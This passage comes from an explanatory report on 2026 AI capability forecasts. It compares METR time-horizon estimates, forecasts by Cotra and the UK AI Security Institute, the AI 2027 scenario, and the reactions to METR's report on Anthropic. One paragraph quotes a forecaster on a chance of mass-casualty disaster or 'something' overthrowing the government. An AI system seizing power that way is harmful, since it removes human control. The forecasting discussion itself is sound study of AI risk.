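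Within two months, Cotra considered her January forecast much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. This revision may have gone too far. If Astra's horizon of a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and less than half of her March guess. But that figure comes from a new suite, and Cotra had expected METR to struggle to measure such long horizons at all.

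Other forecasts based on past trends were also too slow. The UK AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time on cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, and then saw models exceed both trends. *Think Fast*, the study of how long a task models can manage without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon without a written chain of thought ("no-CoT") at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the estimate's lower limit of 8 minutes was above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

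The forecasters all extended past trends, and the same burst of progress in 2026 affected all their forecasts. Because their misses are not independent, they are weaker evidence that forecasters generally expect capabilities to arrive too late than the same number of separate misses would be. They would not justify shortening every future forecast.

#### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. According to Naam, in the scenario models can by about now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year, on a scale like METR's. A two-month task is about eight times as long as Astra's reported horizon of one working week, a difference of three doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the scenario is about 11 months ahead of the measured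 horizon. Naam finds a much larger gap, more than 100-fold, between the scenario and the tasks that agents complete inside AI companies.

However, thezvi notes that METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If both comparisons with *AI 2027* are right, the scenario overestimated both how fast time horizons would grow and how long they would need to be before AI systems substantially sped up research.

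#### The November 2026 updates

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect dramatic change sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as writing that an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government.

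Mother Jones describes such a short timescale as an outlier. Even among people who worry about such extreme risks, the consensus is that they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thinks it is clearly a mistake to dismiss the possibility.

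The agreement among the updates is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them respond to the same report, from which Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. thezvi, by contrast, argues that forecasters should have made many of the updates months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace.

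Small changes in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast by years, so thezvi recommends preparing for more than one date. On this view, an adequate plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.
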